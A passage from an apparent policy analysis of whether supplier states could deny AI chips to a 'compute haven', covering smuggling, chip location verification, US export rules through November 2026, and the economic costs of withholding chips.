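China might still supply a haven with chips to gain a friendly government in a useful place, or to show that American export controls don't work. It helped Pakistan's nuclear programme despite the danger of nuclear weapons spreading, partly because Pakistan was a useful ally against India. It seems quite plausible that China would supply a few thousand chips for political reasons, but a sale of several hundred thousand seems unlikely while Chinese developers are still short of them.

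### Open models and scattered sites

A haven may not need its own frontier training run if someone else has published a good model. Its developers could download the weights, remove the safeguards and train the model further for a particular task. This further training can take far less compute than the original run. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, and that turning it into R1, a model released in January 2025 that reasons through problems step by step, took about 147,000 more. The 146,000 chips in the worked example could do that much additional work in about an hour.

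Developers now spend much more compute on this later stage of training, so the saving for a newer model would probably be smaller. Open models usually trail the best closed ones, and a developer who starts from an open model has to make up the difference. Downloading a model would therefore let a developer get close to the frontier with little compute, but staying ahead of everyone else would still take a great many chips.

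Withholding chips can do almost nothing to stop people from altering open models, because a few hundred chips are enough and companies and universities in dozens of countries can get that many. A haven would therefore add little to the danger. A government worried about altered models would do better to look at which weights developers publish.

#### Training over many sites

In ordinary training, the chips share their results after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually sit close together. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results, so the sites exchange far less data and can use slower connections between cities or countries.

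Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. The worked example would need about 30 such groups, each drawing around 9 MW. A 9 MW site looks like many ordinary data centres, so it is harder to spot than a single site drawing 265 MW.

Spreading the chips across sites doesn't reduce the number that the developer needs, and may increase it, since some computation is wasted whenever the sites' copies of the model drift apart. But it lets the developer use chips in several countries. If supplier states allowed every country 10,000 H100s without review, fifteen countries could together provide enough for the example. A company could rent from all of them, even if none of their governments wanted to host a haven.

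Public experiments have been far smaller than the worked example. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines in several countries, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or about 1/8,000 of the compute in the example. Large companies have connected their own data centres for bigger runs, but they had fast private links and controlled every site fully.

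A haven could also combine chips too slow to need an export licence. A chip just below the main American threshold has less than a third of the H100's TPP, so replacing 146,000 H100s would take about 480,000 of them. The unrestricted chips are also inefficient because of the separate limit on performance relative to chip area. An order for half a million would very likely be noticed.

### Which sources could support a frontier run

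The example is the size of a 2025 run. A run one year later is projected to use 730,000 H100s, more than a haven could get from some of the sources that look sufficient for the 2025 run.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Compared with 146,000 | Compared with 730,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global, from a plea deal | 1,776 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Super Micro case, as alleged | 141,000 | 97% | 19% |
| All smuggling to China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 4.5 times | 90% |
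| Chips rented by Chinese companies | About 1 million | 7 times | 1.4 times |
| Huawei's whole output in 2026 | Under 1 million | Up to 7 times | Up to 1.4 times |

A haven could realistically do the larger training run only with rented chips. It would otherwise need nearly three-quarters of the chips Huawei makes in a year, or more smuggled chips than China is thought to have obtained in two years. It could do a run like Grok 4's with help from China or a very successful smuggling network. With open models, it could do useful and possibly dangerous work using hardly any chips, but that work could not include new large-scale pre-training.

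The premise about substitutes therefore holds well enough for buying chips, but it fails for renting them unless supplier states also control access to data centres.

### Finding the chips

Supplier states can close off these sources only if they know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because many small sites can work together as one large data centre and only a few manufacturers make the chips.

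The Megaspeed case illustrates what a registry could do. If a registry listed 136,000 processors and only 86,000 were on site, an auditor who asked to see 30 at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding them all. Checking just ten would reveal a gap 99% of the time. The registry would not show where the rest had gone, or whether there was an innocent explanation, but investigators would know to ask while the evidence was still recent.

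#### Checking a chip's location

The location checks proposed for the Secure Chips Agreement also have to identify the chip that replies, so the chip signs its reply cryptographically. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Delaying the reply could make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

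Nvidia could add location verification with a software update to the chip, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The article estimates that good accuracy worldwide would require fewer than 500 servers. Ansari cites a lower estimate of several dozen, but the difference matters little when the chips being monitored cost billions of dollars.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but perhaps not a site in southern Johor from one in Singapore, and it can't tell apart two data centres in the same city.

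Someone with physical access to a chip might also extract the secret key that it uses to sign its answers. Another machine could then pass as that chip. As a possible remedy, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by tiny differences in its hardware, which are harder to copy than a key. The method recognised up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

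#### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders cleared it in early December for inclusion in the annual defence bill. It is not law yet, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

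ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version does not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, and lets existing security practices count towards compliance. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, which could be either a location check or a periodic audit of the buyer's site.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" does not mean random. An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them. She says she has no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the earlier calculation about missing chips depends on it. The department could fix this in its own rules by requiring visits at short notice.

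The industry's main objection to chip tracking has weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

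#### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It was optional at first, as Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reported. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool lets them prove the identity and location of their chips to American export inspectors.

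It covers over 100,000 processors so far, about 0.5% of the 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. It also has not announced penalties for companies that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software runs on the customer's servers, and its cryptographic check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains. The check would not work on the H100s in the worked example.

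Customers may accept Nvidia's fleet intelligence tool anyway if it helps them buy chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a sales executive at an American server company with business in Malaysia said his company would install it if that made approval more likely. A buyer who expected to need another delivery next year would also have a reason to leave it running.

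#### Inspecting large sites

Observers who cannot enter a site can still measure its power use or detect its heat with infrared cameras. Ansari warns that neither method can distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and that no published study has measured how often power readings would give a false alarm. These methods could still show that a country had built a 265 MW data centre, which would give supplier states enough reason to ask who was using it.

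A single inspection can also miss what happens later. One broker's order for 2,400 chips was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia, yet Epoch AI lists those chips among alleged smuggling cases. Security cameras or repeated location checks would make it harder to move chips after an inspection.

All these methods work better against smuggling than against a country that changes its policy. If supplier states sold 146,000 chips to a government that later became a haven, every chip would still be at its registered location. Inspectors would have to find out who was training on the chips, and the haven could refuse to tell them.

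## How the supplier states treat third countries now

Since November 2026 the US government has expected chip sellers to find out who is using the chips in their foreign customers' data centres, and it treats a customer's silence as a warning sign. It wants to keep Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad. Belfield's argument requires supplier states to refuse chips to a country because developers there could avoid safety rules, and none is known to have done this. Their treatment of third countries since 2023 is the best guide to whether one would.

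### Licences and caps

In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips far beyond China. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) lists 45 destinations, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve an application unless it came from a country under an American arms embargo, in which case it would normally refuse. A Chinese company could not avoid refusal by ordering through a subsidiary in Dubai. BIS added the third countries because it had seen Chinese buyers use some of them to get chips, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

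The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week, in January 2025, went much further. It required a licence for advanced chips everywhere and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy as many chips as they liked. Countries under an arms embargo, including China, could expect a refusal. Every other country had a cap of 790 million TPP, which it could double by making security commitments to the US government, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The capped countries included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates.

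Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) says that a company from a capped country could, if it passed a certification, buy more than six times the TPP allowed for the whole country. Buyers of small amounts needed no licence. The table converts these allowances into H100s and shows how long the run in the worked example would take if one developer had all the chips in an allowance.

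| Allowance | TPP | H100s | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 24 years |
| National cap | 790 million | 49,900 | 293 days |
| National cap with security commitments | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 146 days |
| One certified company | Over 4.7 billion | Over 299,000 | Under 49 days |

The cap would therefore have slowed a 2025 training run but not prevented it. A 2026 run that needed 730,000 H100s for 100 days would have taken about four years under the basic cap. A country that wanted to host frontier development would have needed certified companies.

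Certification mostly concerned security. According to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, certified companies had to secure their chips and data to the FedRAMP High standard, which the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified data in the cloud. They also had to meet requirements on ownership, staff, suppliers and cybersecurity. American and allied companies with a worldwide certificate had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The rule also set standards for storing the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. It placed no limits on publishing open weights, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

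This policy came closer to conditional access than any other American chip policy. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) describes the policy's aim as giving access to those who accept "certain safety and security mitigations". But the conditions BIS listed were about theft and diversion, so a developer in Warsaw could have met all of them and still trained a model nobody had tested for dangerous abilities.

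The caps never took effect, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. BIS stopped enforcing the rule at once but kept the older licence requirements, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A supplier state that sorted countries by their safety laws could expect similar complaints from those in the lower group.

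### The Gulf deals

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia got better terms by negotiating directly. In May 2025 the United States signed an AI framework with the Emirates. Reuters reported that a preliminary version would allow the country to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year, a fifth of them for the Abu Dhabi company G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Neither figure shows how many chips were delivered.

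At about 54,000 TPP per chip, 35,000 chips come to 1.89 billion TPP, so each company could buy about 2.4 times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country. TPP exaggerates what these chips can do in training, because it is based on their fastest low-precision operations. For the 16-bit operations in the worked example, the 35,000 chips would equal roughly 80,000 H100s, which could finish the run in about six months.

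In July 2026 the United States moved the Emirates into a group of countries otherwise made up of NATO members and other allies. According to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items*, the Emirates is the only member of the group outside the international export-control regimes. Saudi Arabia did not get the same status.

Even after the change, advanced chips sent to the Emirates need a licence unless the recipient is on an approved list, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). The list includes Emirati government agencies, eight American companies (among them Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) and, for 270 days, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. After that, the two Emirati companies must either become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. BIS judges other applicants partly by their record of complying with export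 rules.

BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the easing to the country's defence partnership with the United States and its support for American security interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. The UAE had also reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic investment in AI infrastructure with investment in the United States, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

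The United States has approved large chip sales to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia without asking either, at least publicly, to regulate frontier AI, which is awkward for Belfield's argument. The deals show that Washington will sell chips to a country without frontier safety rules if that country is useful in other ways. Because the Emirates is not a haven, they do not prove that Washington would supply one.

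### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS published an interim final rule, which took effect immediately but is open to comment until January 2027. According to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. It also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule.

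The main new control covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

#### What the threshold allows

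An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them are enough to pass 12 million. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s would also be enough. In 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, 758 H100s working at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier would perform:

758 × 3.96 × 10¹⁴ × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is less than half a percent of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the worked example, which would take these chips about 53 years. They would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. This many chips is therefore far too few for a frontier run, which leaves a wide safety margin if the aim is to stop one.

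The 758 chips would still be enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 in about five months or, in eight days, to do the further training that turned V3 into R1. With cooling, they would draw about 1.4 MW, so nobody would notice them from outside.

A Chinese company could not lawfully get around the limit by renting 700 chips in each of 200 places and training one model on all of them. The rule adds together "linked data centers" that share work as a single resource, even if only a network connects them.

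#### What sellers and data centres must do

Chip sellers must collect evidence that the data centre has checked who its customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this evidence, the seller is presumed to know about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers intermediaries. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that a data centre's customer outside the listed countries may be training models for a company inside one, or providing models to it.

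BIS also claims power over chips after they have arrived. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, BIS regards the change of use as a transfer within the country and requires a separate licence for it. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from the effective date, or until 17 February 2027, to get one. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that data centres without a licence could face restrictions on future exports.

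This could help supplier states deal with a country that becomes a haven after buying its chips, a problem that withholding alone does not solve. They could require data-centre operators to get permission before renting a large cluster to a developer that had not passed a safety review. An operator that ignored the requirement would still have working chips but would risk losing the next delivery, which matters more to a growing business than to one that already has all the chips it needs.

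The rule's legal basis is uncertain, however. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously said its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (2026), but it has not become law. BIS's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. If a court rejected BIS's claim over computing services, the ordinary licence requirements for shipping chips could remain.

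#### The five new countries and the exceptions

A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS will consider American security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how far it cooperates on enforcement.

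Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt in these five countries if the supplier reports the shipments to BIS each month. An American cloud company could therefore ship 146,000 H100s to its own data centre in Johor without a licence, then rent them to a French or American developer. It would need a licence to rent more than the threshold to Alibaba, because the data-centre control has no exemption for American operators. That control does exempt computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop.

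For the Emirates, the July rule had already required licences for everyone except approved recipients, and the November rule keeps that arrangement. Holland & Knight nevertheless list the Emirates requirement among the new ones.

National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have never left the country. The rule would not cover a Chinese company that rented 10,000 H100s in Virginia, although its engineers could train the same model there as in Johor.

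The government also threatened countries themselves. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions. It could also put companies on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers who need a licence for goods others can often buy without one. This threat is the closest current American policy comes to the one Belfield wants to make against a haven. The week before BIS released this rule, Malaysia's trade minister had announced that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

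#### What the rule would do to a haven

The data-centre control would not affect a haven whose developers and customers were American, European or Indian. El Salvador, for example, is not one of the countries to which exporting the chips themselves requires a licence. Now that the worldwide requirement is gone, an American company could apparently ship 146,000 H100s there without a licence if it had no reason to think that Chinese companies or other restricted users would benefit.

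The government could change this quickly. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the group of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The stated ground for adding a country is a risk of diversion, and a haven that kept all its chips at home might not pose that risk. But American law also allows export controls for broader foreign policy reasons, so a president who wanted to stop a haven could probably find the authority.

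The rule also makes it harder for a haven to design its own chips and have TSMC make them. Chip factories and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced AI chips unless the US government has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. According to Holland & Knight, only companies from Taiwan and two groups of favoured countries can qualify as authorised, so even Israeli designers need individual approval.

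### Licences to sell to China

Chinese companies cannot freely rent American chips abroad, but the US government has decided to let some buy them for use in China. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 there. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. On 15 January 2026, BIS began judging licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

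The conditions protect American customers as well as security. An exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

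The cap is high compared with the number of chips a frontier training run uses. If American customers bought 292,000 H200s, Chinese companies could buy 146,000, the number in the worked example. The buyers would not have to show that they had tested their models for dangerous abilities. In the BIS (2026) announcement, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

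The rule set out how BIS would judge applications but did not approve any sales. In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers, but that it had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let them in. There was no evidence by then that any had been delivered. The H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba wanted for South-East Asia were neither approved nor delivered, because BIS returned the applications. Licences are confidential, so later totals depend largely on what companies choose to disclose.

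The change of policy matters more to Belfield's argument than the number of chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes restricting China's access to advanced chips and AI as a stated aim of American controls since 2018. If the US government is willing to relax that aim partly to help its own chip companies, it may be reluctant to deny chips to a friendly country that has broken no American rule.

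### What the conditions are for

The table sorts the conditions by purpose. Diversion includes access by Chinese companies over a network.

| Policy | Diversion | Security of weights and data centres | Investment and trade | Developer safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 licences | Checks on buyers and destinations | None known | None known | None |
| Diffusion Rule, never enforced | National caps and checks on customers | Cybersecurity, staff checks and protection of weights | None known | None |
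| Gulf deals and the July 2026 rule | Export compliance and reporting | Security requirements for G42 and Humain | Matching investment in the United States | None known |
| H200 sales to China | Screening of remote users | Tests of the chips | American customers come first | None |
| November 2026 rule | Customer checks, reports and licences | None; ends the control on weights | Exemptions for American companies | None |

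None of these conditions requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, report safety incidents or get approval for a training run, and none requires a country to impose such duties by law. The Gulf agreements are not fully public, so they could include such a requirement, but the American government would have had little reason to hide it.

Some conditions do cover security, which is one of Belfield's concerns. The Diffusion Rule would have kept companies with badly protected data centres from getting large numbers of chips, which could have made theft of model weights less likely. The November 2026 rule removed the certification scheme and the control on weights. American policy, judged by its published conditions, is now further from Belfield's proposal than it was in January 2025.

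Another purpose of the caps, which the table does not show well, was to keep the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, whether or not anyone planned to divert chips. This would have made a haven in a third country less likely, even though the caps had nothing to do with that country's safety law.

On a more optimistic reading, the United States already has most of the tools it needs to withhold chips over safety. It can add a country to a control list, ask who uses a data centre and threaten a government that ignores violations. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) finds that the government increasingly uses export controls as a general tool of foreign policy. Adding safety to their purposes would be a smaller step than creating the controls from scratch. But the policy towards the Emirates changed from licences to planned caps to a special partnership in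 under three years, so a government considering becoming a haven might well expect to negotiate its way out of any restrictions.

### Whether supplier states agree about unsafe development

Supplier states could more easily join in refusing chips to a haven if they agreed on which dangers it was failing to prevent. They have agreed on some of these dangers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands signed a statement recognising that models might help people make biological or chemical weapons, or might evade human control. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates also signed. The signatories planned to work towards common thresholds for severe risks, but the statement did not say which training runs a government should stop.

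National AI laws differ a good deal. South Korea's law requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP to assess and reduce risks. But the largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year. Japan's law lets the government investigate and give advice, but developers face no penalties for ignoring that advice. Taiwan passed a basic law on AI in December 2025 that sets principles and directs ministries to develop a system for classifying risks.

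| Supplier state | Binding national safety duties for frontier developers | Main contribution to AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Design, and law that covers most advanced AI chips |
| Taiwan | No | Manufacture and packaging |
| Netherlands | Yes, under the EU's AI Act | Lithography machines |
| South Korea | Yes, with small fines | Memory |
| Japan | No | Materials and chipmaking equipment |

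The United States and Taiwan, the two states best able to withhold finished chips, therefore have no such duties of their own. The Netherlands has the strictest rules, which the European Commission can enforce, but it has little control over finished chips.

The American position became slightly firmer on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The EU's AI Act does not routinely require an outside auditor. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also applies to companies, so it gives the US government no test for deciding whether a country's rules are good enough. Nvidia sells the chips that a haven would need, but the accord as reported covers how the signatories govern themselves, not whom they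 supply.

The other suppliers have also given reasons other than AI safety for their chip controls. When the Dutch government announced limits on chipmaking machines in March 2023, it said it wanted to prevent undesirable uses such as weapons, avoid strategic dependence, and preserve the country's technological lead. Japan restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment later that year and said it wanted to prevent military use. In 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of companies that need an export permit.

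In September 2025 Taiwan also acted on its own, announcing restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and told it to leave the capital. Taiwan suspended the restrictions within days, before they took effect, to allow talks. The episode suggests that a supplier state can threaten a third country over something other than diversion. But Taiwan was defending its own diplomatic status, and it might not make the same threat over a model that an American company had trained in Central America.

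Supplier states might agree more easily on how to judge a government's response to an incident than on how to judge its safety laws. If AI agents trained in a haven hacked foreign hospitals and the government refused to investigate, the five would not first need to agree on a standard for testing models, because all of them already treat hacking as a crime. The American threat against countries that tolerate evasion of chip controls could serve as a template. Such a policy would come too late to prevent the first attack, and it would not apply to any haven whose developers had not yet caused visible harm.

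## What withholding chips would cost

Supplier states that refuse chips to a haven lose the sale, and perhaps some investment and goodwill. The haven loses its new data centres and whatever it planned to do with them. No government is known to have refused chips to a country over AI safety, so the best evidence on these losses comes from American controls on Chinese companies and from the first weeks of the November 2026 rule.

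### Lost sales

The 146,000 H100s in the worked example would cost about $5 billion at the 2022 price, less than 5% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter. Nvidia might not lose that money. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in the week of the new rule that she expected results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. She had an obvious interest in reassuring them, but Nvidia already knew about the rule when it forecast that its total revenue would rise from $116 billion to about $130 billion in the next quarter.

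If chips were no longer scarce, a refusal would cost more than the earlier estimate, which assumed that half of a chip's price was profit. Nvidia expects to keep 71% to 72% of its revenue after paying to make its products. Much of that pays for research it would do anyway, so Nvidia would lose nearly 71% of the price of a cancelled sale. On a $2 billion order, the loss would be about $1.4 billion, slightly more than the $1.3 billion of expected harm that the supplier states would avoid by refusing. If Nvidia could resell even a tenth of the chips, refusing would again cost less than the expected harm.

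Losing a whole region would cost more, but Nvidia's accounts don't show how much. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia reported $10.2 billion of revenue from Singapore, or 22% of its total, according to *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year* (Rogelberg, 2026). Nvidia's reports explained that customers centralised their invoices there and that the products almost always went elsewhere. In the next quarter, it began sorting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and Singapore disappeared from the list. The new method doesn't show where the chips are either. If Microsoft puts chips in Johor, they count as an American sale, and sales to Gulf companies are part of "Other".

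Assuming a price of $40,000 per chip, the 70,000 chips that the United States authorised for G42 and Humain would bring in about $2.8 billion. The 500,000 chips a year in the preliminary deal with the Emirates would bring in about $20 billion a year, a little under 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its latest pace. A UBS analyst estimated that export controls put up to 10% of Nvidia's revenue at risk, according to *Nvidia vor den Zahlen*, an article on a German investor site. That would be about $46 billion a year, but the article gives no basis for the figure, which may include far more than South-East Asia and the Gulf.

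### What earlier controls cost American companies

In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) measured the cost of restricting sales to particular Chinese companies. They collected the dates when BIS listed those companies, then used supply-chain records to find the companies' American suppliers. In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by an average of 2.5% compared with what market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion.

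The researchers also compared affected suppliers with American companies of similar size in the same industry that exported to other Chinese customers. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after. Relative to the comparison group, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, while their capital spending did not change significantly. Banks also lent to them on worse terms. The suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

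These percentages probably overstate what withholding chips from a haven would cost, because China is a much larger market than any likely haven and demand for Nvidia's chips now exceeds supply. The $130 billion is also a one-time fall in market value, not a yearly cost. The study did not estimate the controls' national security benefits, so it cannot show whether they were a mistake.

Its finding about unlisted customers may apply more directly. After a listing, suppliers ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50% to 75% more often, perhaps because they feared that those customers would pass goods on or face controls next. Refusing chips to one haven could likewise make companies wary of its neighbours. The losses can also reach people outside the trade. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual funds holding the affected suppliers'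 shares had lower and more volatile returns.

### Investment and enforcement

A rich country that was refused chips could respond by investing elsewhere. In March 2025 the White House announced that the Emirates had committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. If the Emirates withdrew 1% of that over a refusal, the United States would lose $14 billion of investment, nearly three times the value of the chip order in the example. The damage to the American economy would be smaller, because foreign investors keep the profits and other investors would fund some of the same projects. But a president who had announced the $1.4 trillion would be reluctant to lose any of it.

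Enforcement costs the American government little by comparison. BIS had a budget of about $191 million in 2024, and doubling it would cost less than 4% of the price of the chips in the example. Companies and foreign governments do much of the enforcement work. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research says in Latiff and Kok's *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares slump* that the November rule shifted the burden from chipmakers to cloud providers, which now have to investigate their customers.

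Governments in buyer countries may not be ready to help enforce conditions on the chips. On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A small state would probably find enforcement even harder.

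### Malaysia after the November rule

Malaysia's case shows how much a country can lose when its chip supply becomes uncertain, although Malaysia is not a compute haven and the November rule requires licences rather than banning sales. In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing. That was 35.2% of all approved investment, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Much of this investment is still only planned. In November, 55 of the 117 approved data centre projects were operating.

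On 17 November, the day after the US government announced the rule, shares in MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies that build data-centre infrastructure, fell by nearly 20%. Shares in YTL Power, which works with Nvidia, fell by nearly 10%. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned five days earlier in a scandal connected with Megaspeed, so investors already had reason to worry about the region. But the timing suggests the rule was the main cause.

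YTL Power's shares fell another 10.4% on 26 November after news that Nvidia had told Dell and Supermicro to stop sending AI servers to Malaysian buyers, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). Executives at cloud companies in the region complained that American officials had set a deadline for licences without explaining how to apply. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), shipments stopped because Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, so the halt may be temporary. Like the suppliers in the New York Fed study, Nvidia went further than the law required.

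Lenders also became cautious. A banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that his bank had put new data-centre deals on hold and expected to wait three to six months for clarity. AirTrunk, which has more than 420 MW of capacity in Malaysia, postponed plans to raise $1.5 billion. One anonymous source who had managed a Malaysian project guessed that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-East Asia might never be built, but Johor's investment chief did not expect widespread cancellations.

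#### Why the national cost looks smaller

CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could lower Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This worst case assumes six months of disruption to data centres and a delay to a quarter of the capacity under construction. In an economy of roughly RM2 trillion, the loss would be about RM4 billion, or $1 billion.

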